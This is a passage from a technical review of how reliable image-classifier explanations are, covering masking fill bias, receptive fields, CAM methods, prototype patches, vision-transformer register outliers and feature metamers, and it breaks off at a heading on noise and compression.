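If someone paints exactly over a pair of sunglasses in grey, the grey patch has the shape of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether networks use such shapes. They took pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly, masked the relevant object along its outline and measured the accuracy. Then they cut the mask into four quarters, moved each to the opposite corner and measured again. Both masks cover the same area, but the second no longer has the object's shape and exposes parts of the object. Accuracy should therefore rise, and it should rise least for a fill that lets the network use the outline.

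Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object hidden and the highest with the mask broken up, so the network relied on the outline least with this method. With black or grey fill, breaking up the mask raised accuracy much less for sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes and are often black or grey. For T-shirts, accuracy could be higher with the whole shirt hidden than with the broken mask. Training with grey patches didn't remove the effect for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. The fill colour can also lead the network to the wrong class. With black fill, it often took the prairie grouse for a black grouse.

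This matters for superpixels, whose borders often follow the outlines of objects. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the object and kept its surroundings, and the husky search does the opposite, but the boundary has the same shape in both cases. The boundary may also be sharper than it was in the photograph. A white belly has almost no edge against snow but a sharp one against flat grey. A dog-shaped superpixel could then match the selected features mainly because of its silhouette rather than the fur or face. An easy control is to fill the superpixel with one flat colour, leave the grey around it and run this silhouette through the network. If the silhouette matches nearly as well as the real superpixel, the match is weak evidence about what is inside.

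### Better fills, retraining and correction

One response to these problems is to fill the removed region with something less artificial. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and random colours for each pixel, but the results were much the same as with black. Blurring reduced the bias but left some of the content in place, since people could still roughly identify pictures that were blurred all over. The choice of fill also affects explanations. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, its top-ranked regions agreed between colours little more than randomly chosen regions would.

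Inpainting programs fill a gap with invented but plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for them on the ground that plausible pictures stay close to what the network met in training. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, measured how close, and they measured it on features. They hid random superpixels in 10,000 photographs, filled the gaps and collected 2,048 features per picture from a late layer of Inception-V3. The Fréchet inception distance compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the features for real and filled pictures:

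FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + trace( Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½ )

Filling each superpixel with its average colour gave a distance of 30.5. Inpainting with LaMa reduced this to 6.7, but DeepFill, an older inpainting program, raised it to 56.5, so inpainting can be worse than flat colour.

A small distance can also mean that the inpainting failed to remove the object. When Lindl and colleagues hid three rose hips, LaMa redrew them from traces left at the edge of the mask. Such a picture has very natural features even though nothing is missing from it. Widening the mask by 8 pixels solved the problem in that example. They also report somewhat better explanations with LaMa, but to compute their score they crop the highlighted area, stretch it to the input size and run it through the network, so the score relies on a region keeping its features when cut out.

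A more basic drawback of inpainting for matched regions is that it works best when most of the picture remains. With only one superpixel left, the program would have to generate almost the whole image, and the features would mainly describe the generated scene.

Retraining is another remedy. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, many more patches could be removed before its predictions changed. But retraining produces a different network, and a feature mask built for the old one may select something quite different in it.

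The newest remedy leaves the network alone and corrects its output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias as

KL( class frequencies with parts removed ‖ class frequencies for intact pictures )

If a network labels half of a set of intact scans "healthy", but 90% of them once patches are missing, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. In one of their brain scans, a transformer answered "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant patches, even though the tumour was still fully visible. Their correction multiplies the class scores by a matrix and adds constants, both fitted on pairs of intact and incomplete images. For chest X-rays, it reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining and 0.097 for filling the missing patches with an average colour. Making the transformer ignore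 missing patches, as Jain and colleagues recommend, reduced the bias only to 0.150, which suggests that this remedy doesn't work equally well everywhere.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial. Their result suggests that the scores still contain information about the right class, but the correction doesn't help with matching because it comes after the features and leaves them unchanged.

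### Networks that rely on local evidence

The best argument for cutting regions out is that some networks may hardly use the wider context. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't use it. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with most of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so that no feature depends on more than a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every square for every class and averages the scores, ignoring where the squares are. With 33-pixel squares, the right class was among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

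Brendel and Bethge then looked for similar behaviour in ordinary networks. The class scores of VGG-16 correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. In another test, they replaced separate squares of a picture with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. If the parts of a picture contribute independently, the separate effects add up to the joint effect. In VGG-16, the effects very nearly added up for squares more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed more interaction between squares.

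This is encouraging but not conclusive for the husky network, which is a VGG. Brendel and Bethge tested class scores, and interactions between individual features can cancel out in a class score. Their images were also 224 pixels wide, while the husky network's are 64, so 30 pixels is nearly half the width of the husky network's images.

Even in that BagNet, the 33-pixel squares are also too large for most superpixels. A 33-pixel square can't fit inside a superpixel about 22 pixels across, so every feature computed over the superpixel includes some of its surroundings. In a larger region, this affects a smaller share of the features, mainly those near the border. But the share can still be large. In a crop of 100 × 100 pixels, a 33-pixel square lies wholly inside the crop only if its centre is in the middle 68 × 68 pixels, which are 46% of the area.

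### A three-way check

Whether a particular region keeps its features is easy to measure. Zeiler and Fergus had already compared features instead of predictions in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the features changed. For a matched region, one can compare three conditions:

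1. Run the intact photograph and record the selected features at the grid cells that cover the region.
2. Run the region alone, at its original place and size, with flat filler around it, and record the same cells.
3. Paste the region at the same place into several photographs of other classes, and record the same cells again.

As with RELAX, the comparison should exclude the constants that the mask adds. Keeping the region in place and at its original size separates the effects of filler and context from those of moving and enlarging it. If the original search moved or enlarged the region, a further run can show how much difference that made.

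Here is an invented result for four selected features.

| Condition | Features | Cosine similarity to intact |
|---|---|---|
| Intact photograph | (4, 3, 2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Alone on grey | (4, 0, 2, 3) | 0.69 |
| Pasted into a forest | (4, 0, 2, 0) | 0.83 |
| Pasted onto a road | (4, 1, 2, 0) | 0.93 |
| Pasted into a kitchen | (4, 0, 2, 1) | 0.81 |

The first and third features barely depend on what surrounds the region. The second depends on something in the original scene, perhaps the snow, and the road supplies a little of it. The fourth comes mostly from the grey filler. The similarity scores alone would show that something had changed, but not which features or why.

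Chanchal and colleagues used a similar procedure on a large scale but recorded only the predicted class. They pasted small sufficient regions onto 100 flat colours and into 100 photographs of other classes. The regions kept their class much more often on the flat colours. In photographs, even regions that had kept over 90% of the original confidence on their own kept their class only about 20% of the time. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a network gives no class much support on a flat colour, so a small region can easily determine the prediction, whereas a photograph already supports another class. These regions were as small as the search could make them, so a generous crop of a husky's head would probably do better, but a good result on grey alone is still weak evidence.

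Each background should also go through the network without the region, in case the background alone produces the selected features. Pasting leaves a visible join, and repeating the test with a softened edge shows whether the join affects the features. With ten backgrounds, the check takes a few dozen runs, far fewer than RELAX needs for one picture. If the features change mainly because the surroundings are gone, one can widen the region step by step until they stop changing, and report the wider region as the match.

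## Does a place in the feature grid correspond to the same place in the image?

Reading a location from the feature grid requires no cutting or filler, but it assumes that a high value in the top left cell of a feature map comes from the top left of the photograph. Every method that enlarges a feature map or a patch heatmap to the size of the image depends on this assumption. Convolution and pooling keep the cells in order, but it is less certain how much of the photograph affects a cell besides the pixels directly beneath it.

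### The receptive field in VGG16

Two numbers describe the cells of a layer. The width r is the size in pixels of one cell's receptive field, and the step j is the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells. Both start at 1 for the image itself. A layer whose filters are k cells wide and move s cells at a time changes them to

r_new = r + (k − 1) · j

j_new = j · s

The first line holds because the filter covers k − 1 cells more than a single cell would, and those cells are j pixels apart. A 3 × 3 convolution therefore adds 2j to the width. A 2 × 2 pooling step adds j and then doubles the step. For VGG16, the standard 16-layer design, this gives:

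| Layers | Width r | Step j |
|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutions | 5 | 1 |
| Pooling | 6 | 2 |
| 2 convolutions | 14 | 2 |
| Pooling | 16 | 4 |
| 3 convolutions | 40 | 4 |
| Pooling | 44 | 8 |
| 3 convolutions | 92 | 8 |
| Pooling | 100 | 16 |
| 3 convolutions | 196 | 16 |

The last three convolutions account for almost half the width of the final receptive field. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last convolution produces a 14 × 14 grid, and a cell near the middle can depend on about 77% of the image. When the feature map is enlarged to the size of the image, that cell covers a block of roughly 16 × 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the image.

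In the husky network's 4 × 4 grid, the cell centres lie about 8, 24, 40 and 56 pixels from the edge of the 64-pixel input. With the standard design, each receptive field extends 98 pixels from its centre in every direction, so even a corner cell can depend on every pixel of the photograph. Cutting the network after the third pooling step would give an 8 × 8 grid with receptive fields 44 pixels wide, but a feature mask would then select from different, probably simpler features.

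### The effective receptive field

The reply to this arithmetic is that a feature can depend on a pixel without depending on it much. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the influence of a pixel as the rate at which a feature changes when the pixel changes slightly. They call the area with appreciable influence the effective receptive field. (The term is not used consistently. In *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) it means the whole area that can possibly influence a feature.)

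Pixels in the middle have more influence because more paths lead from them to the feature. In a network with a single row of pixels as input and three layers of filters, each three cells wide with equal weights, a feature in the top layer depends on seven pixels. From left to right, these pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the feature. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

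With more layers the pattern approaches a bell curve. Luo and colleagues show that for n layers of equal-weight filters of width k, its standard deviation is

√( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

With 24 layers of 3 × 3 filters, the receptive field is 49 pixels wide and the standard deviation of the influence is 4 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along a row falls within 16 pixels. With 96 layers, about 95% falls within 32 of 193 pixels. The effective field grows with the square root of the depth while the full field grows linearly, so the effective field is a smaller fraction of the full field in deeper networks.

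Trained networks show the same effect, though the pattern is less regular. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its top layer has a step of 16 pixels, like VGG16's, and a receptive field 505 pixels wide. The effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 afterwards. In a smaller network for 32 × 32 pictures, the full receptive field was 74 pixels wide, but the effective field did not quite fill the picture even after training.

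This restores a good deal of locality in large pictures. The strongest influence usually comes from near the centre of the receptive field, so it is reasonable to place a cell's value there, as Network Dissection does. But an effective field 150 pixels across is more than nine times as wide as the block that represents the cell in an enlarged map. Such a heatmap can separate the left of a street from the right, but it can't reliably separate a dog's muzzle from the snow beside it. The bell curve is also an average over many inputs, and in a given photograph a strong edge far from the centre may matter more than a plain patch in the middle.

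The husky network leaves much less room for locality. Through the last three convolutions alone, the second cell in a row of four has 5 paths back to the first cell, 7 to the second, 6 to the third and 3 to the fourth. A third of the paths lead back to the same column, and in two dimensions a ninth lead back to the same cell, compared with a sixteenth if the influence were spread evenly over the grid. From a corner cell, more paths lead to the neighbouring cell than back to itself. Real filters don't have equal weights, and filters with large weights in the middle would keep more of the influence in place.

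One can measure this by dividing the photograph into 16 blocks, painting over one block at a time, and recording how much the selected features change in each of the 16 cells. This takes 17 runs, including one of the intact photograph. If painting over a block mainly changes the matching cell, position in the grid is a fair guide to position in the photograph. The filler used to cover the blocks also affects the result, but it would have to change distant cells most to make a well-ordered grid look disordered.

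### Class activation maps and pixels the network cannot use

The original class activation map (CAM) is for networks that average each feature map over its positions and then compute the class score y as a weighted sum of the averages. With B_v for the map of filter v and w_v for its weight, the class activation map at row i and column j is

M(i, j) = w₁B₁(i, j) + w₂B₂(i, j) + …

The average of M over the grid equals y, apart from any constant the classifier adds, so the map divides the score among the cells.

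Grad-CAM extends this to other networks by replacing w_v with an average gradient:

α_v = average over all (i, j) of ∂y / ∂B_v(i, j)

M(i, j) = ReLU( α₁B₁(i, j) + α₂B₂(i, j) + … )

Averaging the gradients causes a problem when the classifier gives different weights to different positions, as VGG's does. Suppose one filter has a grid of two cells, with the value 2 at the top and 3 at the bottom. The classifier multiplies the top value by 1 and the bottom value by 0, so y = 2. The gradients are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies each value by this average, which gives the top cell 1 and the bottom cell 1.5. The bottom cell gets the higher score even though it has no effect on y.

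Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved that this is to be expected in a simple network with one convolutional layer, one pooling step and a single layer of weights that leads to the class score. They set the weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew all the others at random. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least a positive constant times the overall brightness of the patch of pixels there. The constant is the same in both halves and grows with the number of filters. Any patch that isn't entirely black therefore gets a positive expected score, even in the lower half, which the classifier cannot use.

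Part of the reason is the final ReLU. With random weights, its input is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so its average output is positive. The theorem covers an untrained network, so by itself it is weak evidence about a trained one.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network like VGG16 on ImageNet, with the last pooling step removed so that the classifier receives a 14 × 14 grid. They kept the weights from the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training. Those rows make up 64% of the grid, but only 24% of the image has no effect on the class score, because the receptive fields of the remaining rows extend downwards. Calculating VGG16's receptive fields recursively gives the same result. The fifth row's centre is 72 pixels from the top of the image and its receptive field extends another 98 pixels down, to pixel 170, so the bottom 54 rows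 of pixels cannot affect the score.

The blocked network still had the right class among its top five for 87.0% of pictures, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the block. To test the maps, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of pictures, each with one picture for each of 100 animal classes. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows of pixels come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. For STACK-GEN, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped each picture so that one animal lay mostly in the blocked strip.

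They divided the Euclidean length of the map's values in the blocked strip by the length for the whole map. For comparison, the strip in a completely even map would hold 24% of the total but score √0.24, or about 49%.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
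| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

All the methods except HiResCAM gave importance to pixels that could not affect the class. EigenCAM did worse than an even map, which contains no information. Most of the others did clearly better than an even map, though some of that advantage is expected from any method that highlights the more prominent animal at the top.

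The results for AblationCAM are especially informative because it intervenes on the network, setting each feature map to zero and recording how far the class score falls. This measures only how much each filter matters. The method then applies that one number to every position in the filter's map, which reintroduces the error.

HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient instead of an average:

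M(i, j) = ReLU( B₁(i, j) · ∂y/∂B₁(i, j) + B₂(i, j) · ∂y/∂B₂(i, j) + … )

In the two-cell example, this correctly gives 2 and 0. In the blocked network, the gradients in the bottom nine rows are zero, so the map is zero there too. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% is unable to affect the class. The rows of pixels in between can affect it through the receptive fields of the cells above them. HiResCAM correctly identifies the cells that the classifier uses, and the error comes from reading those cells as pixels.

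These failures matter most for networks like VGG, whose classifiers treat each position separately. If a network averages its last feature maps before a single layer of weights, the gradient is the same at every position, and the Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and original class activation maps match. The husky mask treats each position as a separate feature, so adding up the kept features in each cell would avoid Grad-CAM's error. It would still have HiResCAM's limitation, which is severe here because the receptive fields cover the whole photograph.

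### Prototype patches that miss their pixels

Part-prototype networks build the link between features and places into the classifier. They compare each cell of the feature grid with a set of learned vectors, called prototypes, and classify the picture by how well its best cells match. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, studied two of them, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. For a cell with feature vector z and a prototype p, ProtoTree computes the similarity as

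s = e^( −‖z − p‖² )

which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. ProtoPNet uses a logarithmic formula that also falls with distance. Both networks take the highest similarity in the grid for each prototype. ProtoPNet combines these scores in a weighted sum, and ProtoTree uses them to choose a path through a decision tree.

After training, the method replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any cell of any training picture, so every prototype comes from a real place in a picture. An explanation then shows a patch of the new picture beside a patch of the training picture. Like the search for the husky's superpixels, this matches vectors by resemblance, but both vectors come from whole pictures, with no filler. Both methods are weakest at drawing the patches. They enlarge the grid of similarities and crop around the highest values, ignoring the size of the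 receptive field, which ProtoPNet's code computes but never uses.

To test whether the patches contain the pixels that produce the similarity, Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened the highest-ranked pixels, up to 2% of the picture, and measured what fraction of the original similarity remained in the same cell. A value near 1 means the blackened pixels hardly mattered. The table gives the averages for patches in test pictures, using ResNet-50 features.

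| Network and pictures | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged grid was barely better than random pixels. The proposed fixes, SmoothGrads and Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), both work back from the best-matching cell to the pixels, and neither requires retraining. SmoothGrads averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image and multiplies them by the pixel values. PRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with an extra rule for the similarity step.

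The choice of method can change what a user concludes about the network. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With the enlarged grid, 51.9% of ProtoTree's patches in test pictures were background, which suggests that the network recognises birds by their surroundings, such as branches. With PRP, the figure was 0.5%. For ProtoPNet, which used pictures already cropped to the bird, the figures were much closer, at 8.8% and 8.0%.

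The reassuring PRP figure is evidence about the network only if PRP identifies the right pixels. PRP did best in the deletion test, but in ProtoTree 65% of the similarity remained on average. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the paper, cites earlier evidence that imprecise patches in ProtoPNet can also hide a real bias, such as a reliance on watermarks.

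Extending the deletion to 10% of the picture gave an indirect measure of the effective receptive field. For ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet-50, blackening less than 2% of the pixels removed 80% of the similarity. With VGG19, a slightly deeper VGG network, it took about 7%. In a 224 × 224 picture, 7% is the area of a square 59 pixels wide, while the full receptive field in VGG19's last layer is wider than the picture. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that most of the effect on a feature comes from a small part of its receptive field. But a square that size would cover 85% of the husky network's input.

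### Background patches in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, attention can bring information into a patch's vector from anywhere in the picture, and the influence of other places doesn't fall off in a bell curve around the patch. Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and comes to summarise the whole picture.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some patch vectors stop describing their patches. They studied DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. In its largest version, most patch vectors have a length between 0 and 100, but 2.37% have a length above 150. These outliers mostly lie in uniform background, where a patch is very similar to its neighbours.

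Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single patch vectors to find out what the outliers contain. The models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from ordinary vectors and 22.8% of the time from outliers. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers, but classified the whole image far better. On a dataset of aircraft models, accuracy was 17.1% from one ordinary vector and 79.1% from one outlier. A patch of empty sky can therefore have features that identify the aircraft, and a heatmap that peaks there would be misleading.

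"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes adding a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the network can use for image-wide information. In networks trained with registers, the outliers disappeared and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. A method that finds objects from the patch features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset with DINOv2, but did slightly worse with OpenCLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions.

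In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2. They also found outliers in several small networks, so size alone doesn't explain them. The pattern changed in transformers that shrink their grid in stages, as convolutional networks do. In one of these, the outliers' positions could be recovered perfectly from their features. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the underlying cause is still unknown.

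Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in one version of OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer. They could make the outliers appear anywhere in the grid, even in the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' highest values to chosen patches and setting them to zero elsewhere. The image itself did not change, so an outlier's position cannot be evidence of what the image contains there. Moving the outliers to an added blank vector worked about as well as trained registers and needed no retraining. Suppressing the neurons lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the network relies on having the outliers somewhere.

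Researchers disagree about what the outliers contribute. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes them as nearly constant terms that stabilise attention. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) offers a way to reconcile this view with the classification results. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, the longest register vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different pictures, because a few very large entries dominate it. The network scales those entries down before the next attention step, so the smaller entries can still carry information about the particular picture.

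Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of vector and linked the outliers to texture and background instead. They used the small DINOv2 and labelled the longest 2.37% of vectors as outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues had found no real outliers in that network, so the result probably describes ordinary background patches.

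Registers make heatmaps cleaner but not necessarily correct. Lappe and Giese examined attention maps, which show how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer. They computed the class token's output from the patches alone, without the registers, and compared it with the normal output. The outputs nearly matched in the two smaller DINOv2 networks but diverged in the two larger ones, because much of the class token's information there came from the registers. For one picture with a clean, plausible attention map, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the full output, meaning the two were essentially unrelated. The difference was smaller for most pictures.

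Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that long vectors are only a symptom. They compared every patch vector with the class token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the box around the object. It did in 42.7% of pictures for an ordinary vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a residual network, where they used the average of all the cells instead of a class token. Masking the half of the patches most similar to the class token barely changed accuracy, while masking the least similar patches lowered it sharply. In that transformer, a heatmap of similarity to the class token would therefore mostly highlight patches that barely affect accuracy.

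Their explanation is that training rewards only the right label for the whole picture, while attention lets information about the object spread into the more numerous background patches. Two experiments support this. Larger patches, which reduce the share of background, raised the proportion of pictures with the best patch inside the box from 44% to 52%. Restricting attention to nearby patches in a smaller transformer raised the proportion from 50.1% to 59.8%. Both changes reduced classification accuracy, which fell from 72.3% to 63.9% with restricted attention. Shi and colleagues propose forming the class token from only the patches whose features are most stable under smoothing, and report improvements on 12 benchmarks. The method applies during training, so it can't correct the heatmaps of an already trained network.

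## Do similar features mean similar image content?

Suppose that a superpixel keeps its features when cut out, and that its position causes no confusion. If it shows dark fur and its features resemble those of the husky target, a reader might conclude that the target features stand for dark fur. The network computes features from image content, so this inference runs in the opposite direction. It is safe only if no other image content could produce similar features.

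### Many images, one feature vector

A filter with the weights 1 and −1, followed by a ReLU, gives 3 for the pixel pairs (5, 2), (9, 6) and (3, 0), and 0 for every pair whose second pixel is at least as bright as the first. Max pooling then keeps only the largest of every four values. If two images have the same features at one layer, they also have the same features at every later layer.

Comparing the number of colour values with the number of features gives a minimum for how many independent ways a picture can change while its features stay the same. The husky network's input has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values, and the chosen layer has 8,192 features. For small enough changes, a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling is almost always linear, so there are at least 12,288 − 8,192 = 4,096 independent ways to alter the picture slightly without altering any feature. If only the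 200 or so features that the mask keeps have to match, there are at least 12,088 such ways. However, this count covers only small changes, which may be invisible. It also gives no minimum for changes within one small superpixel, since a hundredth of the picture has only about 123 colour values, fewer than the number of features to match.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the loss layer by layer in nine networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they collected the small patches of input that its filters cover, and tried to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output at that place. Their score is

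R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction. Among layers with filters larger than 1 × 1, seven of the networks, including VGG16, scored close to 1.0 at the start and only 0.1 to 0.4 at the end. The ReLU is one cause. Another is compression: in VGG16's last layers, a patch has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 values and the output at that place has 512.

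These scores overstate the loss somewhat, because Spiridonov and colleagues mostly used linear reconstruction and more flexible methods recovered more. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so the whole feature map may preserve details that the output at one place does not. The trend also has exceptions. For example, the last such layer of EfficientNet-B0 still scored 0.79.

A feature can therefore reliably detect a kind of content even though many of its matches show something else. Suppose that 90% of dog-face regions closely match some target, and only 1% of other regions do. In a photograph with 2 dog-face regions and 98 others, we would expect 1.8 correct matches and about 1 false one. Only about 65% of the matches would then show a dog's face, and in a photograph without a dog, none would.

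### Rebuilding pictures from features

Feature inversion is a direct way to find out what a feature vector preserves. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λ · R(x)

where Φ(x) is the feature vector of the current image and Φ₀ is the one to reproduce. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search towards images that look natural.

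In a network much like AlexNet, several layers kept enough information for a photographically accurate reconstruction of the image. Reconstructions from deeper layers varied more. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed five different pictures from the 1,000 numbers just before the softmax, and all five gave practically the same network output. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from features. It recovered the colours and rough outlines of a picture from the higher layers, and even from the class probabilities.

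So deep features still carry a good deal of information about the image, which partly supports inferring image content from them. How much they carry depends on the training. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared two families of image networks that differ only in their training objective, and found that training on image-based tasks preserved significantly more of the image than training to match pictures with captions. A recognisable reconstruction also depends partly on R(x), or on what the second network learned about typical photographs, so it can look more certain than the features alone justify.

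The opposite error is possible too, because very different feature vectors can represent the same picture. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructed images from deliberately perturbed VGG19 features, and the reconstructions from early and middle layers stayed faithful even when the perturbation was large. A region with a low similarity score may therefore still have the right content, and a search that ranks regions by similarity could miss it.

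### Matching images that people cannot recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues ran the inversion without R(x) and tested the resulting images on people. These images are called model metamers. A model metamer's features at a chosen layer nearly equal those of a natural image, although the two images may otherwise differ. The researchers used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "dog", "truck" and "oven". For each photograph and layer, they adjusted a noise image over 24,000 steps to minimise ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the photograph's features and A′ is the new image's features.

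An image qualified only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and the two had similar enough features. On three different measures, their features had to match more closely than those of a million randomly chosen pairs of training images. Participants then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 icons, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

When 22 participants tried to recognise metamers from five standard networks, their accuracy fell with layer depth and was close to chance at the last layers. People had recognised about 89% of natural photographs in an earlier laboratory version of the task, and the online participants did at least as well. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for five networks trained on larger datasets and for networks trained without labels.

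This is strong evidence against the general claim that similar features imply similar content. The features matched across a whole layer, with correlations close to 1. Matching only the few hundred features kept by a feature mask is an easier condition, so more images can meet it.

It is weaker evidence about the husky's superpixels, which come from a real photograph. Earlier work found that tiny amounts of noise can make a network misclassify a picture, but Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such noise has a fine, structured pattern that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A search limited to parts of photographs will hardly ever find a metamer that looks like noise. But a superpixel surrounded by flat grey isn't a natural image either, and a network can also confuse natural regions. Girshick and colleagues found one feature that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

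The mismatch also depends on the network. Feather and colleagues tested adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite small changes chosen to mislead it. This made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's R(x) helped an ordinary network less. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that much of what its features ignore is specific to that network. A simple check is therefore to run the matched region through a second network and see whether it also resembles the husky in that network's features.

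Early layers may be a problem too. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered images along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and measured when people noticed. People were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer features than to changes based on late-layer ones, which suggests that the network and human vision agree less well in early processing. The images varied in summary statistics of texture, and participants had to spot a difference rather than name an object, so the result qualifies Feather and colleagues' finding but doesn't contradict it.

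### The level set of a single feature

A level set contains all the images that give a feature the same value:

Ω_c = { images I for which f(I) = c }

where f(I) is the feature's value for image I. The metamers of a whole feature vector are the images that lie in the level sets of all its features at once. Adding features to the comparison can only shrink this shared set, which is a good reason to match whole vectors instead of single features.

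In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Wang and Ponce (2022) studied how varied a unit's level set is, meaning the set of images that produce the same response. They searched among images from a generator controlled by 4,096 numbers, for 60 units in each of six layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. One kind of search started from an image that strongly activated the unit and looked for the most different image with a given response. Another started from random images and ended further from the strongly activating image in every layer, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in two middle layers and more in later ones.

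Wang and Ponce conclude that a unit generally has several separate peaks, meaning that dissimilar images activate it strongly but no gradual path of images that activate it equally strongly connects them. This conclusion assumes that a search from one peak would have found any such path, which is hard to guarantee. The finding that a wide range of images activates a unit strongly doesn't depend on that assumption.

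They also recorded neurons in monkeys. One neuron responded to a reddish round object, and its response hardly changed when they shifted the object's colour through the whole colour wheel. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast all activated it strongly. Someone who saw only the apple might have called it an apple neuron or a green neuron. Many other level sets had no simple description, so even a large collection of matching regions may not be enough to name a feature.

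### Noise and compression

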